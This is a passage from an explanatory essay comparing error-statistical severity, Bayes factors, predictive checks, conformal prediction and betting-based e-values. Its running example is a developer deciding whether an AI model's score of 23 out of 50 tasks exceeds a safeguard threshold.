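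The same applies to the model. If the developer had forecast a success rate of 0.05, a score of 23 would clearly show that something was wrong with the forecast or the test. The claim that the rate is above 0.46 would still have a severity of 0.44. A rate of 0.60 would explain the score far better than 0.05 would, but that would be little reason to believe the rate is 0.60, since a model with that rate would score 23 or lower only 3% of the time.

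### Rebuilding severity from Bayes factors

Van Dongen and colleagues also complain that Mayo's measure does not reward risky predictions. In an example they take from the psychologist Paul Meehl, one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts it on the third, fourth and seventh. If both are right, the second success is far more impressive.

They propose to measure this with the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. On their account, severity comes from hypotheses that make specific and sharply different predictions, because the experiment is then more likely to favour one of them strongly. A good design should also keep the probability of misleading evidence low.

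Van Dongen and colleagues give an example with two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate below 0.5 for treatment A and above 0.5 for treatment B. A specific hypothesis puts A between 0.2 and 0.3 and B between 0.7 and 0.8. They compare each hypothesis with a model that allows any pair of rates, and suppose that a quarter of the patients on A and three quarters of those on B recover. The Bayes factor in favour of the specific hypothesis is 4.37 with only four patients per treatment, while the vague one reaches only 3.89 with twenty. The specific hypothesis is also riskier, because its support falls quickly if the results are outside the predicted range.

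Precision counts differently in Mayo's measure. The claim that the model's success rate lies between 0.44 and 0.48 agrees very well with 23 out of 50, but it has not passed a severe test, because models with rates of 0.40 or 0.52 would often score about the same. The developer would need many more tasks to support such a narrow claim. Mayo answers the complaint about risk by saying that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities already measure this. That reply explains why a precise claim is easy to refute with enough data, but it gives a forecaster no extra credit for correctly predicting a narrow range, which was the point of Meehl's example.

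Mayo's argument is stronger when it concerns evidence after the data are in. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that the Bayes factor stays the same whether or not the researchers tested severely, so they assign severity to the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. But they also offer a Bayesian version of her principle, under which there is evidence for a claim if and only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the probability of misleading evidence for the claim, assuming that its competitor is true, is low. Mayo objects that these conditions cannot both be necessary for someone who holds the likelihood principle, the view that all the evidence in the data lies in how probable the data are under each hypothesis. On that view, a high Bayes factor is evidence for the claim regardless of how the experiment was designed.

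The Bayesian version also tests a claim against only one rival, while Mayo's requires testing it against every way it could be false. Van Dongen and colleagues say that one white swan is a stringent enough test of "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is that all swans are black, but that a large sample is needed if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. They infer that severity is always relative to a rival hypothesis. Mayo finds it silly to call a single white swan good evidence for 90%, since it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%.

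Mayo's objection is strong against tests that compare two hand-picked hypotheses. She says it does not extend to Bayesian inference in general, and a Bayesian could give some prior probability to every possible success rate. She recommends that researchers who use Bayes factors also report how severely their data have tested each claim. Van Dongen and colleagues do not appear to have answered her since, and none of the comments under *My BJPS paper* (2025), the blog post in which she announced her reply, is from them.

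### Severity when there is only one run

The developer can calculate severity from a single score because the repetitions in the calculation are hypothetical. But Mayo shares Fisher's distrust of isolated results. In *Statistical significance and its critics*, Mayo and Hand (2022) write that an isolated p-value is not enough even to establish a genuine statistical effect. In their view, a good test generally combines several smaller tests, each designed to find a different flaw.

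These smaller tests need not repeat the original one. Mayo and Cox discuss an unexpected effect that someone notices while looking through the data. In a laboratory science, they consider an attempt to replicate it virtually obligatory. Where that isn't possible, researchers should look for other data that bear on the question. A small p-value is very hard to interpret in such a case, because nobody can say how many other patterns would have attracted attention. A developer who notices an unexpected skill while reading the model's answers has this problem, unlike one who named the total score and the forecast in advance.

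Mayo's example of piecemeal testing is the 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured how much the sun bends starlight. Astronomers first had to establish that the bending was greater than the amount derived from Newton's theory. They then tested and rejected rival explanations one at a time to show that the sun's gravity caused the bending. They could not estimate it precisely until the radio observations of quasars in the 1960s.

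The developer can also test rival explanations one at a time, and each check has its own severity. If a search of the training text would probably have found any leaked answers, and it found none, the developer has evidence that there was no leak. A search for exact copies of the tasks provides much less evidence if the text might contain paraphrases.

None of these checks makes the estimate of the success rate more precise. If the developer's policy requires extra safeguards above 0.40, the single score gives a severity of 0.77 for the claim that the model is over the limit. Mayo sets no universal threshold, so the developer has to decide whether 0.77 is enough to act on. The opposite claim, that the rate is at most 0.40, has a severity of only 0.16, because a model with a rate of exactly 0.40 would solve more than 23 tasks 16% of the time. The test would therefore give almost no support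 to a developer who wanted to show that the model did not need the safeguards.

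## The Bayesian view: how far the score should change a belief

The severity of 0.77 measures how well the score of 23 tested the claim that the success rate is above 0.40, but someone deciding about safeguards may want to know how probable that claim is. Bayesian statisticians try to calculate this by starting with the claim's probability before the test and using the score to work out how far to change it.

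### Probability for a single case

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief, so there is no need to imagine the developer running the test many times. The developer is uncertain about one model's success rate, whether or not the test could be repeated.

Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, makes the strongest case for this view. He measures uncertainty as we measure length, by comparison with a standard, which for him is drawing a ball at random from an urn. If the developer thinks "the forecast is wrong" is as uncertain as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls among 100, its probability for that developer is 0.10. Lindley applies the same comparison to a nuclear explosion within 50 miles of the reader next year, an event that has no long run of repetitions.

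Lindley then argues that such numbers must obey the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose the developer would pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the forecast is right, and 10 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is wrong. The two tickets cost $1.05 together and pay exactly one dollar, so the developer loses 5 cents whether or not the forecast is right. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and only someone whose probabilities follow the rules is safe from it. He also derives the same rules in other ways, including from scores that penalize inaccurate forecasts, which trainers have used with weather forecasters.

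These arguments are good reasons to keep one's beliefs consistent with each other, but they don't determine which beliefs to start with. Two developers could start with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60 and both be consistent. Lindley accepts this. He says that over fifty years in statistics he moved from frequentist methods to a search for objective starting points, and then to the view that probabilities are personal.

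### From prior odds to posterior odds

The rule for changing a belief, which Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, calls conditionalization, is that the new probability of a hypothesis should equal its old probability conditional on what one has learned. For a hypothesis H and data x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | x) = P(H) × P(x | H) / P(x)

P(H) is the prior probability and P(H | x) the posterior. P(x) is difficult to calculate, because it averages over every hypothesis. But the same equation holds for a rival hypothesis K, and dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

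P(K | x) / P(H | x) = [P(K) / P(H)] × [P(x | K) / P(x | H)]

In words, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

In the 50-task example H is the forecast of 0.30, which gives a score of exactly 23 a probability of 0.0067. The rival is that the success rate is something else. That gives no probability for a score of 23 until the developer says how plausible each of the other rates would be. A simple choice is to spread belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the binomial formula over those rates makes all 51 possible scores equally probable, so each has a probability of 1/51, or 0.0196. The Bayes factor against the forecast is

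0.0196 / 0.0067 = 2.9

If the developer gave the forecast a 10% chance of being wrong, the prior odds were 1 to 9. The posterior odds are 2.9 to 9, which is a probability of 2.9/11.9, or about 25%. The developer should still think the forecast is probably right, even though the score fell outside a range that should have held 97% of the time.

The answer depends on both the prior probability and the alternative:

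| If the forecast is wrong, the rate is | Bayes factor | Wrong, from 0.01 | Wrong, from 0.10 | Wrong, from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2.9 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| anywhere from 0.30 to 1 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60 | 9.5 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| exactly 0.46 | 17 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The last row gives the largest factor any alternative can produce, because no rate makes a score of 23 more probable than 0.46 does. But nobody proposed 0.46 before the test. A developer who chooses it because the model solved 46% of the tasks has fitted the alternative to the data, and would find a rate that fits better than the forecast after almost any score.

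A Bayes factor can also support the test hypothesis, which a p-value can't do. If the model had solved 15 tasks, that score would have had a probability of 0.122 under the forecast, about six times the 0.0196 under the even spread. The probability that the forecast was wrong would then have fallen from 10% to below 2%.

### Why a p-value of 0.012 can go with weak evidence

A score of 23 was improbable if the forecast was right, but it was also fairly improbable if belief was spread over every other rate, because most of those rates predict a different score. Rates of 0.80 and 0.10, for example, both make 23 successes almost impossible. Only rates between 0.30 and about 0.63 make the score more probable than the forecast does, and the others lower the average probability. A small p-value does not reflect this, because it is calculated from the test hypothesis alone.

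The p-value also includes the probability of scores more extreme than the one that occurred. Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, consider this the main cause of the gap. They imagine a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light when it does. The light shows that the true weight is above 100, perhaps far above. If heavy weights count against a hypothesis, a stuck reading is therefore stronger evidence against it than a normal reading of 100.

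The effect is large in the 50-task example. If the developer knew only that the score was 23 or more, the Bayes factor against the forecast would be about 45, because such a score has a probability of 28/51, or 0.55, under the even spread and 0.0123 under the forecast. Once the developer learns that the score was exactly 23, the Bayes factor drops to 2.9, because 23 is the weakest evidence against the forecast in that range. The p-value and the Bayes factor conflict even more clearly at a score of 21. That score has a one-sided p-value of 0.048, which is significant at the usual level, but it is slightly more probable under the forecast than under the even spread.

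### Limits on how strong the evidence can be

A critic could object that the even spread is an unreasonable alternative and that a better one would bring the Bayes factor into line with the p-value. Several Bayesians have therefore calculated the largest factor that any reasonable alternative could give. Edwards, Lindman and Savage began this work in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research* (1963). Their most generous limit allows any alternative, even one chosen to fit the data perfectly. In the 50-task example, this limit is 17, as shown in the table.

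Berger and Sellke extended the work to more restricted alternatives, for tests of whether a normal mean has a particular value. They gave the test hypothesis a prior probability of one half, then looked for the alternative that would damage it most. The table shows the lowest posterior probability the test hypothesis can reach, for three two-sided p-values:

| Permitted alternatives | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
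|---|---|---|---|
| any | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.0044 |
| symmetric about the tested value | 0.227 | 0.068 | 0.0088 |
| symmetric, and never more probable farther away | 0.290 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| normal, centred on the tested value | 0.321 | 0.133 | 0.0235 |

Even the alternative least favourable to the test hypothesis leaves it with a probability more than twice the p-value. Berger and Sellke regard the third row as a fair meaning of "objective", because that kind of alternative does not favour particular values. By that standard, a result just significant at 5% leaves the test hypothesis at least a 29% chance of being true.

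Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, found a formula that needs only the p-value. If the test hypothesis is true and the data are continuous, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally probable. If it is false, small ones should be more probable. Sellke and colleagues describe that tendency with the curves

f(p) = a × p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1

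where a smaller a means a stronger pull towards zero. Since the density under the test hypothesis is 1, f(p) is itself the Bayes factor against it. It is largest at a = −1/ln p, where it equals

1 / (−e × p × ln p)

For p = 0.05 this is about 2.5, and for p = 0.01 it is 8. The developer's 0.0123 gives

1 / (2.718 × 0.0123 × 4.40) = 6.8

With a prior of 0.10, a factor of 6.8 raises the probability that the forecast is wrong to 0.43.

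The formula fits the example only roughly, because the developer has a one-sided p-value and a whole number of tasks. (The two-sided value of 0.020 would give 4.7.) The factor can also exceed 6.8. It does so for the alternative of 0.30 to 0.60, and it would be 14 if the developer had named a rate of 0.50 in advance. Both cases require a fairly good guess, made before the test, about where the true rate would lie if the forecast failed. Without such a guess, 6.8 is on the high side, since the formula uses the curve least favourable to the test hypothesis.

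Sellke and colleagues also made the point without using anyone's beliefs. They simulated a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs had a negligible effect, and picked out the trials with a p-value very close to 0.05. Whatever effects they gave the other drugs, at least 23% of these trials involved a useless drug, and the share was typically near 50%. For p-values close to 0.01, it was at least 7% and typically near 15%. The simulation is the best answer to someone who suspects that the gap comes from Bayesian philosophy, because it concerns only how often results with a given p-value are false. The percentages still depend on how many of the drugs were useless. If two thirds had been useless, the minimum at 0.05 would have been 35%.

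### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The same p-value can be weak evidence against a hypothesis in a small sample and strong evidence for it in a large enough one. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys noticed this first, and Lindley made it famous in *A Statistical Paradox* (1957).

Suppose researchers test whether a normal mean has a particular value, and n observations give an average t standard errors away from it. Under the alternative, their belief about the mean follows a normal curve centred on the tested value and as wide as the variation among single observations. Statisticians call this a unit-information prior, because it carries about as much information as one observation. Berger and Sellke's formula for the Bayes factor in favour of the test hypothesis is then

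√(1 + n) × exp(−t² / [2(1 + 1/n)])

A two-sided p-value of 0.05 fixes t at 1.96. The exponential part hardly changes as n grows, but the square root keeps growing:

| Observations | Distance from the tested value, in standard deviations | Factor in favour of the test hypothesis | Its probability, from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 4.6 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 46 | 0.98 |

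The second column shows why the paradox occurs. In a huge sample, an average can be 1.96 standard errors from the tested value and still be extremely close to it. Under the alternative, most of the prior probability was on values much farther away, so this average was very unlikely. It was also unlikely under the test hypothesis, but much less so.

The developer would face the same reversal with a longer test. A score of 333 in 1,000 has nearly the same p-value as 23 in 50, but it favours the forecast over the even spread by about 2 to 1. Lindley concluded that a 5% result in a small sample does not mean the same as a 5% result in a large one, so a significance level cannot measure doubt.

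Error statisticians agree with part of this, since they too interpret the two scores differently. Lindley also noted that the Neyman–Pearson theory does not require the same significance level at every sample size. But in *P-values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016), Mayo rejects the idea that a highly significant result could count as evidence for the hypothesis it contradicts.

Her complaint has force when the alternative is careless. If the developer had expected any improvement to be small, with a rate somewhere between 0.30 and 0.35, the same 333 successes would count about 8 to 1 against the forecast. So the large sample favours 0.30 only over an alternative that gave nearly all its probability to rates far from the observed one. A Bayesian can accept this and say that it is why people should state their alternatives. But "the evidence supports the forecast" is still incomplete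 until someone adds what the forecast was compared with.

### Where the prior comes from

Fisher, as quoted by Sprenger, called degrees of belief "mere psychological tendencies", useless for scientific purposes. He did not consider Bayesian reasoning illogical, but he thought scientists rarely have reliable information for choosing a prior. The developer has to choose both the 10% chance that the forecast is wrong and the spread of belief over other rates. The spread affects the Bayes factor, but Berger and Sellke stress that the 10% chance does not, so two people who disagree about that chance can still agree on the factor.

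Subjective Bayesians reply that people who interpret a score always have some opinion about the forecast, and that hiding it helps nobody. Good (1950) wrote in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that leaving out the initial probability of a hypothesis gives "only a superficial appearance of objectivity". Readers who do not know how implausible the hypothesis was beforehand may think it more probable than the author does. The developer's 10% could come from experience, such as how often earlier forecasts of this kind failed.

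Objective Bayesians want a standard starting point that does not depend on the analyst. An even spread is the obvious candidate for someone who knows nothing, but the encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* records the old charge that it leads to inconsistencies. Consider the chance that the model solves two given tasks in a row, which is the square of its success rate. The probability that this chance is below 0.25 is 50% under an even spread over success rates, but only 25% under an even spread over the chance itself. Someone who knows nothing about one quantity surely knows nothing about the other, yet the two priors disagree. The disagreement makes little difference here, because the second prior gives a Bayes factor of 2.7 instead of 2.9.

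The width of the alternative's spread can distort the result much more. In the case with 50 observations and a p-value of 0.05, making the alternative ten times as wide raises the factor in favour of the test hypothesis from 1.1 to about 10, with no change in the data. Lovric (2025) argues that this is different from Lindley's effect, which comes from a growing sample, and that even prominent Bayesians have confused the two. An analyst can produce the width effect at will, without more data, by claiming to know less. The effect is limited for the developer because a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the alternative can only be so wide.

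Berger and Sellke recommend reporting the result for a wide range of priors so that readers can find their own. Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, would include at least one standard prior so that outsiders can compare studies. Reporting a range works well when the conclusions agree, but in the developer's case the probability that the forecast is wrong runs from 3% to 90%, even without the rate of 0.46. The single score is too weak to bring people with such different priors to agreement, and a report that gave only one of these figures would hide that.

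### Belief concentrated on one value

The calculation that began with a 10% chance of error assigned the other 90% to a success rate of exactly 0.30. Critics object strongly to placing so much belief on a single value. Mayo quotes George Casella and Roger Berger, who in 1987 described it as "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible", where H0 is the test hypothesis.

Jeffreys thought science needs such spikes. He argued in *Theory of Probability*, first published in 1939, that observations can make a precisely stated hypothesis either highly probable or negligibly so, and that a hypothesis given zero probability at the start can never become highly probable. Lindley's best example is from genetics, where the parameter he wanted to test is exactly one half if two genes are on different chromosomes, because they are then inherited independently. In an organism with many chromosomes,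 two genes chosen at random are probably on different ones, so most of the belief should go on one half.

Berger and Sellke add that the spike need not sit on a single point, since a point is a good approximation to a narrow interval. They also answer the charge of bias by arguing that the opposite conclusion requires a biased analysis. For a p-value of 0.05 to leave the test hypothesis with a probability of 0.05, an analyst would have to give that hypothesis a prior probability of only 0.15 and then choose the symmetric alternative least favorable to it. They doubt that anyone would accept such an analysis if the analyst described it openly.

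That is a good defence for genes, but the developer's 0.30 is only a projection from earlier models, and nobody would be surprised if the truth were 0.28 or 0.33. Berger (2003) notes that the conflict with p-values arises mainly for precise hypotheses, and that Fisher's and Jeffreys's numbers are often similar for one-sided ones. Howard describes a comparable case in which investigators want to know whether English or Scottish herds have a higher proportion of infected cattle. They are certain the two proportions differ at least slightly, so there is no natural value for a spike.

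If the developer instead spreads belief evenly over all success rates, the posterior probability that the rate is 0.30 or less is 0.008, close to the p-value of 0.012. The probability that the rate is above 0.40, where the policy requires extra safeguards, is 0.81. With 90% of the belief on 0.30 and the rest spread evenly, that probability is only 0.20. The same score therefore leads to opposite conclusions about the safeguards, depending only on how far the developer trusted the forecast before the test.

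### Explanations nobody listed

A posterior probability also depends on the list of hypotheses. Lindley applied his method to a telepathy experiment in which a Mrs Stewart made 37,100 guesses, each with a one-in-five chance of success. She was right 9,410 times, when chance alone would give about 7,420. Starting from even odds, he calculated that the probability that she was only guessing was about 1 in 10^140, and called the evidence for her telepathic powers "rather strong".

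The figure rules out only a success rate of exactly one in five. Cheating or careless procedures could also have raised the rate, and would explain the score just as well as telepathy does. A sceptic who thought cheating a million times more probable than telepathy before the experiment should still think so afterwards, however many guesses were correct.

The developer has the same problem with leaked answers. Suppose the 10% prior is split evenly between a more capable model and a leak, and the score is equally likely under either explanation. The 25% posterior is then also split evenly, so the probability that the model is more capable is only about 12%.

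Bayesians can complete any list of hypotheses by adding "something else" with a small prior probability. But nobody can say how probable a score of 23 would be under an explanation nobody has thought of, so the developer can't calculate how far the score should raise the probability of "something else". The Bayes factor between two listed hypotheses still holds after the addition because it depends only on those two, but their posterior probabilities and the 25% no longer hold.

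Sellke and colleagues recommend their formula for this situation, in which someone doubts a statistical model but has no specific alternative in mind. Other Bayesians check a forecast directly against the data without naming an alternative. The developer can use either method to detect that the forecast may have failed, but to calculate the probability that the model needs safeguards, the developer must still list the possible explanations and assign a prior to each.

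## Reading the range as a forecast: predictive checks and bets

The developer's expected range of 9 to 22 depends on a guess about the model's success rate and a calculation of how scores vary around that rate. A surprising score may be evidence against either one, so some statisticians judge the forecast as a whole.

### Box's two kinds of inference

The statistician George Box used Bayesian methods but thought that Bayesians also needed something like a significance test. In *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), he divided scientific learning into estimation and criticism. In estimation, scientists assume a model and work out what the data imply under it, and Box thought Bayes' theorem was enough for this. In criticism, they ask whether the model could plausibly have produced the data.

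Posterior probabilities can mislead badly because they depend on which models the investigator lists. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives a hypothetical example in which three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, but a fourth, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking the data against the third model's predictions might have exposed the problem and given clues to the fourth.

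Box treated the prior as part of the model. Before the test is run, this model gives a probability for every possible score, and these probabilities form the prior predictive distribution. To calculate it, the developer averages the binomial probability of each score over all success rates, weighting each rate by the prior. The prior predictive p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one, which for Box meant a score no more probable than the observed one.

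He illustrated this with ten trials and a prior centred on a success rate of 0.2. Three successes give a p-value of 0.42, which is no reason to question the model, but eight give 0.0013, which casts doubt on it. Bayes' theorem would still produce a posterior distribution after eight successes, but it would resemble neither the prior nor the data, and the investigator would see no sign of the problem in the calculation. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, therefore recommend drawing conclusions from a posterior only after a predictive check has failed to discredit the model.

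If the prior puts all its weight on a single rate, Box's check becomes the ordinary binomial significance test. Box considered this the most satisfactory justification for that test. He thought such a sharp prior might suit ten spins of a five-sided top that seemed properly balanced, but the developer's 0.30 is much less certain.

### The 50-task example with an uncertain forecast

Suppose that before the test, the developer describes this uncertainty with a Beta(9, 21) distribution over success rates from 0 to 1. Its mean is 9/30, or 0.30, as before. It gives roughly a two-thirds probability to rates between 0.22 and 0.38, and carries about as much information as seeing a model of the same ability solve 9 of 30 tasks.

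Averaging the binomial formula over this curve gives

P(k) = C(50, k) × B(9 + k, 71 − k) / B(9, 21)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The mean is still 15, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, rises from 10.5 to

10.5 × 80/31 = 27.1

More than half of this variance comes from not knowing the rate, and the rest from chance.

| | Rate exactly 0.30 | Rate uncertain, Beta(9, 21) |
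|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Expected range | 9 to 22 | 6 to 26 |
| Probability of the range | 97% | 96% |
| Probability of 23 or more | 0.012 | 0.083 |

The score of 23 is now inside the range. (Box's definition of extreme also counts scores of 6 or lower, which raises the p-value to 0.12.)

A range that leaves out the forecaster's own uncertainty produces false surprises. If Beta(9, 21) describes what the developer knows, but the developer publishes the range of 9 to 22, about 18% of such tests will give a score outside it, not the stated 3%. This mistake is probably common. French (2026), in *Bayesian Statistics*, argues that all statisticians ignore some of the uncertainties they should address, and that this may be one reason some research has failed to replicate.

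The developer has to choose the width before seeing the score, since anyone can explain away a surprise by widening the range afterwards. A wide range also makes real changes harder to detect. A model with a success rate of 0.46 would score above 22 slightly more than half the time, but above 26 only about 16% of the time. At the extreme, with an even spread over all rates, no score could count against the forecast. Priors can also be too favourable. A guide by AFIT, the US Air Force Institute of Technology, notes that someone could choose a prior that makes acceptance of a new system inevitable, and discusses Box's check as a way to catch priors that conflict with the test data.

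A score inside the range can still change the developer's beliefs a great deal. A score of 23 successes in 50 tasks is inside the range, but combining it with the Beta(9, 21) prior gives a posterior of Beta(32, 48), with a mean of 0.40. The probability that the rate is above 0.40, the level above which the policy requires extra safeguards, rises from 12% to 49%.

### Checking the model after fitting it

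Box's check works badly when nobody meant the prior as a forecast. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, imagine 100 measurements with an average of 5.1 and a largest value of 8.1. The analyst knew nothing about the true mean, so they used a uniform prior from −100,000 to 100,000. Under the prior predictive distribution, a largest value of 8.1 is extremely small, although the data are not odd.

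Gelman and colleagues recommend a posterior predictive check instead. The analyst fits the model to the data, then repeatedly draws a value of the unknown quantity from the posterior and simulates a new data set with it. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real one. For the 100 measurements it is about 15%, which is unremarkable. They explain the difference by saying that they treat the prior as an "outmoded first guess", while Box treats it as a true description of a population.

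For the developer's score of 23 out of 50, the posterior predictive p-value is about 0.28. This is the probability that a model with the updated success rate would score 23 or more, but the developer wants to know whether the original forecast was good. With a flat prior, the p-value would be about 0.55, and it would be near one half for almost any other score, because the success rate is fitted to the score. Box's check is therefore the right one for the total score.

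Posterior predictive checks are more useful for features that the fitted statistical model does not automatically reproduce, such as the clumping of results within task families. If the tested model solved all or none of the tasks in five of the ten families, fewer than one in a hundred simulated tests would show as much clumping.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a case from their research on American voters. Their first model assumed that income affected voting equally in every state. Graphs comparing the model with the survey data showed a poor fit, so they let the effect vary between states. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They had rejected the first model without having a specific alternative, and the way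 it failed suggested the next one. Gelman and Shalizi see this as the purpose of checking a model, since they assume from the start that it is false in some respect.

Critics object that a posterior predictive check uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to test it. The statistician David Draper showed the effect in a comment on Gelman and colleagues' paper, using one of their examples. The example modeled deaths among insurance customers and assumed that death rates never fall with age. When Draper fitted the model without the customers aged 63, the most probable number of deaths at that age was 27 times as probable as the actual number. When he included them, the ratio fell to 9, because the model had partly adapted to the data that looked odd.

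As a result, posterior predictive p-values cluster around one half when the model is correct, instead of spreading evenly as ordinary p-values do. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, proposed two alternative p-values to address this. According to their *Rejoinder* (2000), the commentator Michael Evans argued that the only way to avoid using the data twice is to fit the model to one part and test it on another. The developer could split the 50 tasks this way, but would then learn only whether the two halves agree.

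Gelman replies that the posterior predictive p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not it is evenly spread. It is the probability, given the model and the data, that a replication would look at least as extreme as the observed data. This is a good answer to the objection that the calculation is invalid, but it doesn't make the check more sensitive. A very small value is still a clear warning, but a value like 0.28 gives little reassurance. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) presents a newer method whose p-values are evenly spread when the model is correct, apart from approximation error, so that a 5% threshold gives 5% false alarms.

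Draper also revived the old objection to tests without an alternative, arguing that the choice of what to check already reflects a suspicion about what might be wrong. The check for clumping does reflect a suspicion, but a vague one is enough, and the developer doesn't have to assign it a prior probability. Gelman and colleagues compare the analyst to a shopper who can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one in the shop.

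### Ranking the new score against earlier forecasts

The developer can also do without a probability model, given a record of earlier forecasts. Suppose the developer has forecast the scores of n earlier models from a trend and recorded how far each model exceeded its forecast. The test then assumes that the new model's deviation is exchangeable with the others, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 deviations is equally probable. The new one is then as likely to be the largest as any other. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of a family of forecasting methods built on this idea, gives the p-value as

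p = (number of deviations at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

where the new deviation counts as one of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(n + 1). With nine earlier models, even a perfect score could not give a p-value below 0.10. The developer needs 19 earlier models to reach 0.05, and more than 80 to reach the 0.012 of the binomial calculation.

The same reasoning gives an expected range. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) shows that this range contains the new deviation with the stated probability, whatever the sample size or the distribution of the deviations. With 19 earlier models and no ties, there is a 95% probability that the new deviation will not be the largest. The range allows for bad guesses about success rates and for clumped tasks, because both affected the earlier deviations too. But the rank test doesn't measure how far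 the new deviation exceeds the previous record. If a score of 23 is a record deviation, a score of 45 would get the same p-value.

Exchangeability is doubtful when models keep improving. Later models tend to score higher, so raw scores are not exchangeable and the developer has to use deviations from the trend instead. But a trend line fitted to the earlier models passes close to them, while the new model lies beyond its end, where predictions are usually worse. Full conformal prediction makes the comparison fairer by including the new model in the data and measuring each model against a fit to all the others, but it can't make the newest model exchangeable with the earlier ones. If the developer used a new training method or far more computing power, which is when a warning would be most useful, the old deviations may be a poor guide to how large the new one should be.

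### Betting against the forecast

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes testing a forecast by betting against it. Shafer interprets a forecast as an offer to sell any payoff for its expected value. Before the test, a sceptic chooses and buys a payoff that is never negative, and so can lose only the stake. The factor by which the bet multiplies the stake, now usually called an e-value, measures the evidence against the forecast. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might deserve attention and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive.

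Suppose the sceptic thinks the success rate is 0.45. The natural bet pays, for each score, its probability at 0.45 divided by its probability at the forecast rate of 0.30. For a score of 23 that is

(0.45/0.30)^23 × (0.55/0.70)^27 = 16.7

This is also the Bayes factor between the two rates. Shafer proves that every such bet implies an alternative hypothesis in this way, even if the person betting has none in mind. An ordinary significance test is an all-or-nothing bet, which pays 1 divided by the false alarm rate if the test rejects and nothing otherwise. The table shows how four bets would have multiplied the stake at different scores:

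| Bet declared before the test | Score 15 | Score 22 | Score 23 | Score 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 0.45 | 0.09 | 8.7 | 17 | 1,500 |
| The rate is anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2,500 |
| All or nothing on 23 or more | 0 | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| All or nothing outside 9 to 22 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The 81 is 1 divided by the p-value, so converting a p-value into a bet makes it look much more impressive. But only a sceptic who had named 23 as the cut-off in advance would have won that much, and one who had named 24 would have lost everything. Shafer says pretending to have known the result when placing the bet "would be cheating".

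He recommends bets that pay gradually. A sceptic who believes the rate is 0.45 does best in the long run with the first bet, because winnings from successive bets multiply and this bet has the fastest expected growth. If the rate really is 0.45, a 50-task test typically multiplies the stake by about 12. The sceptic can calculate this before the test and see that a test this short is unlikely to give conclusive evidence.

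The bet also limits false alarms. If the forecast is right, the average payoff equals the stake, so the probability of multiplying the stake by 20 or more is at most 0.05. If it were higher, those payoffs alone would bring the average above the stake. The bet on 0.45 is well below this limit, because it reaches a factor of 20 only for scores of 24 or more, which have a probability of 0.006 if the forecast is right. If the rate is 0.45, the bet reaches 20 about 39% of the time, whereas an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the forecast 71% of the time. Bon and Robert (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, likewise point out that e-values need more extreme data than p-values to reject a hypothesis.

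In return, the factor of 17 is easier to combine with later results than the p-value of 0.012. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) shows that people can generally multiply e-values from successive tests and keep the limit on false alarms, even if they decide on each new test only after seeing the earlier results. A developer who can't repeat the 50-task test could therefore run a different test next year and multiply its e-value by 17.

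Someone with an e-value can also choose the significance level after seeing the score, which Neyman and Pearson's rule does not allow. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) shows that the best tests that permit this choice reject at level α whenever the e-value is at least 1/α, so an e-value of 17 allows rejection at a level of about 0.06.

Betting also deals with selective reporting, as long as the developer counts every stake. If the developer bet one dollar on each of twenty tests, got back 17 dollars on one and lost the other bets, the total return would be 17 dollars on 20 dollars staked.

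E-values can also be used with exchangeable deviations, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. One simple e-value is the new model's distance from the trend divided by the average of all n + 1 distances. Unlike a rank, it reflects how far the new model is from the trend. But it can never exceed n + 1, so a short record still limits the evidence.

### What a bet means when there is only one

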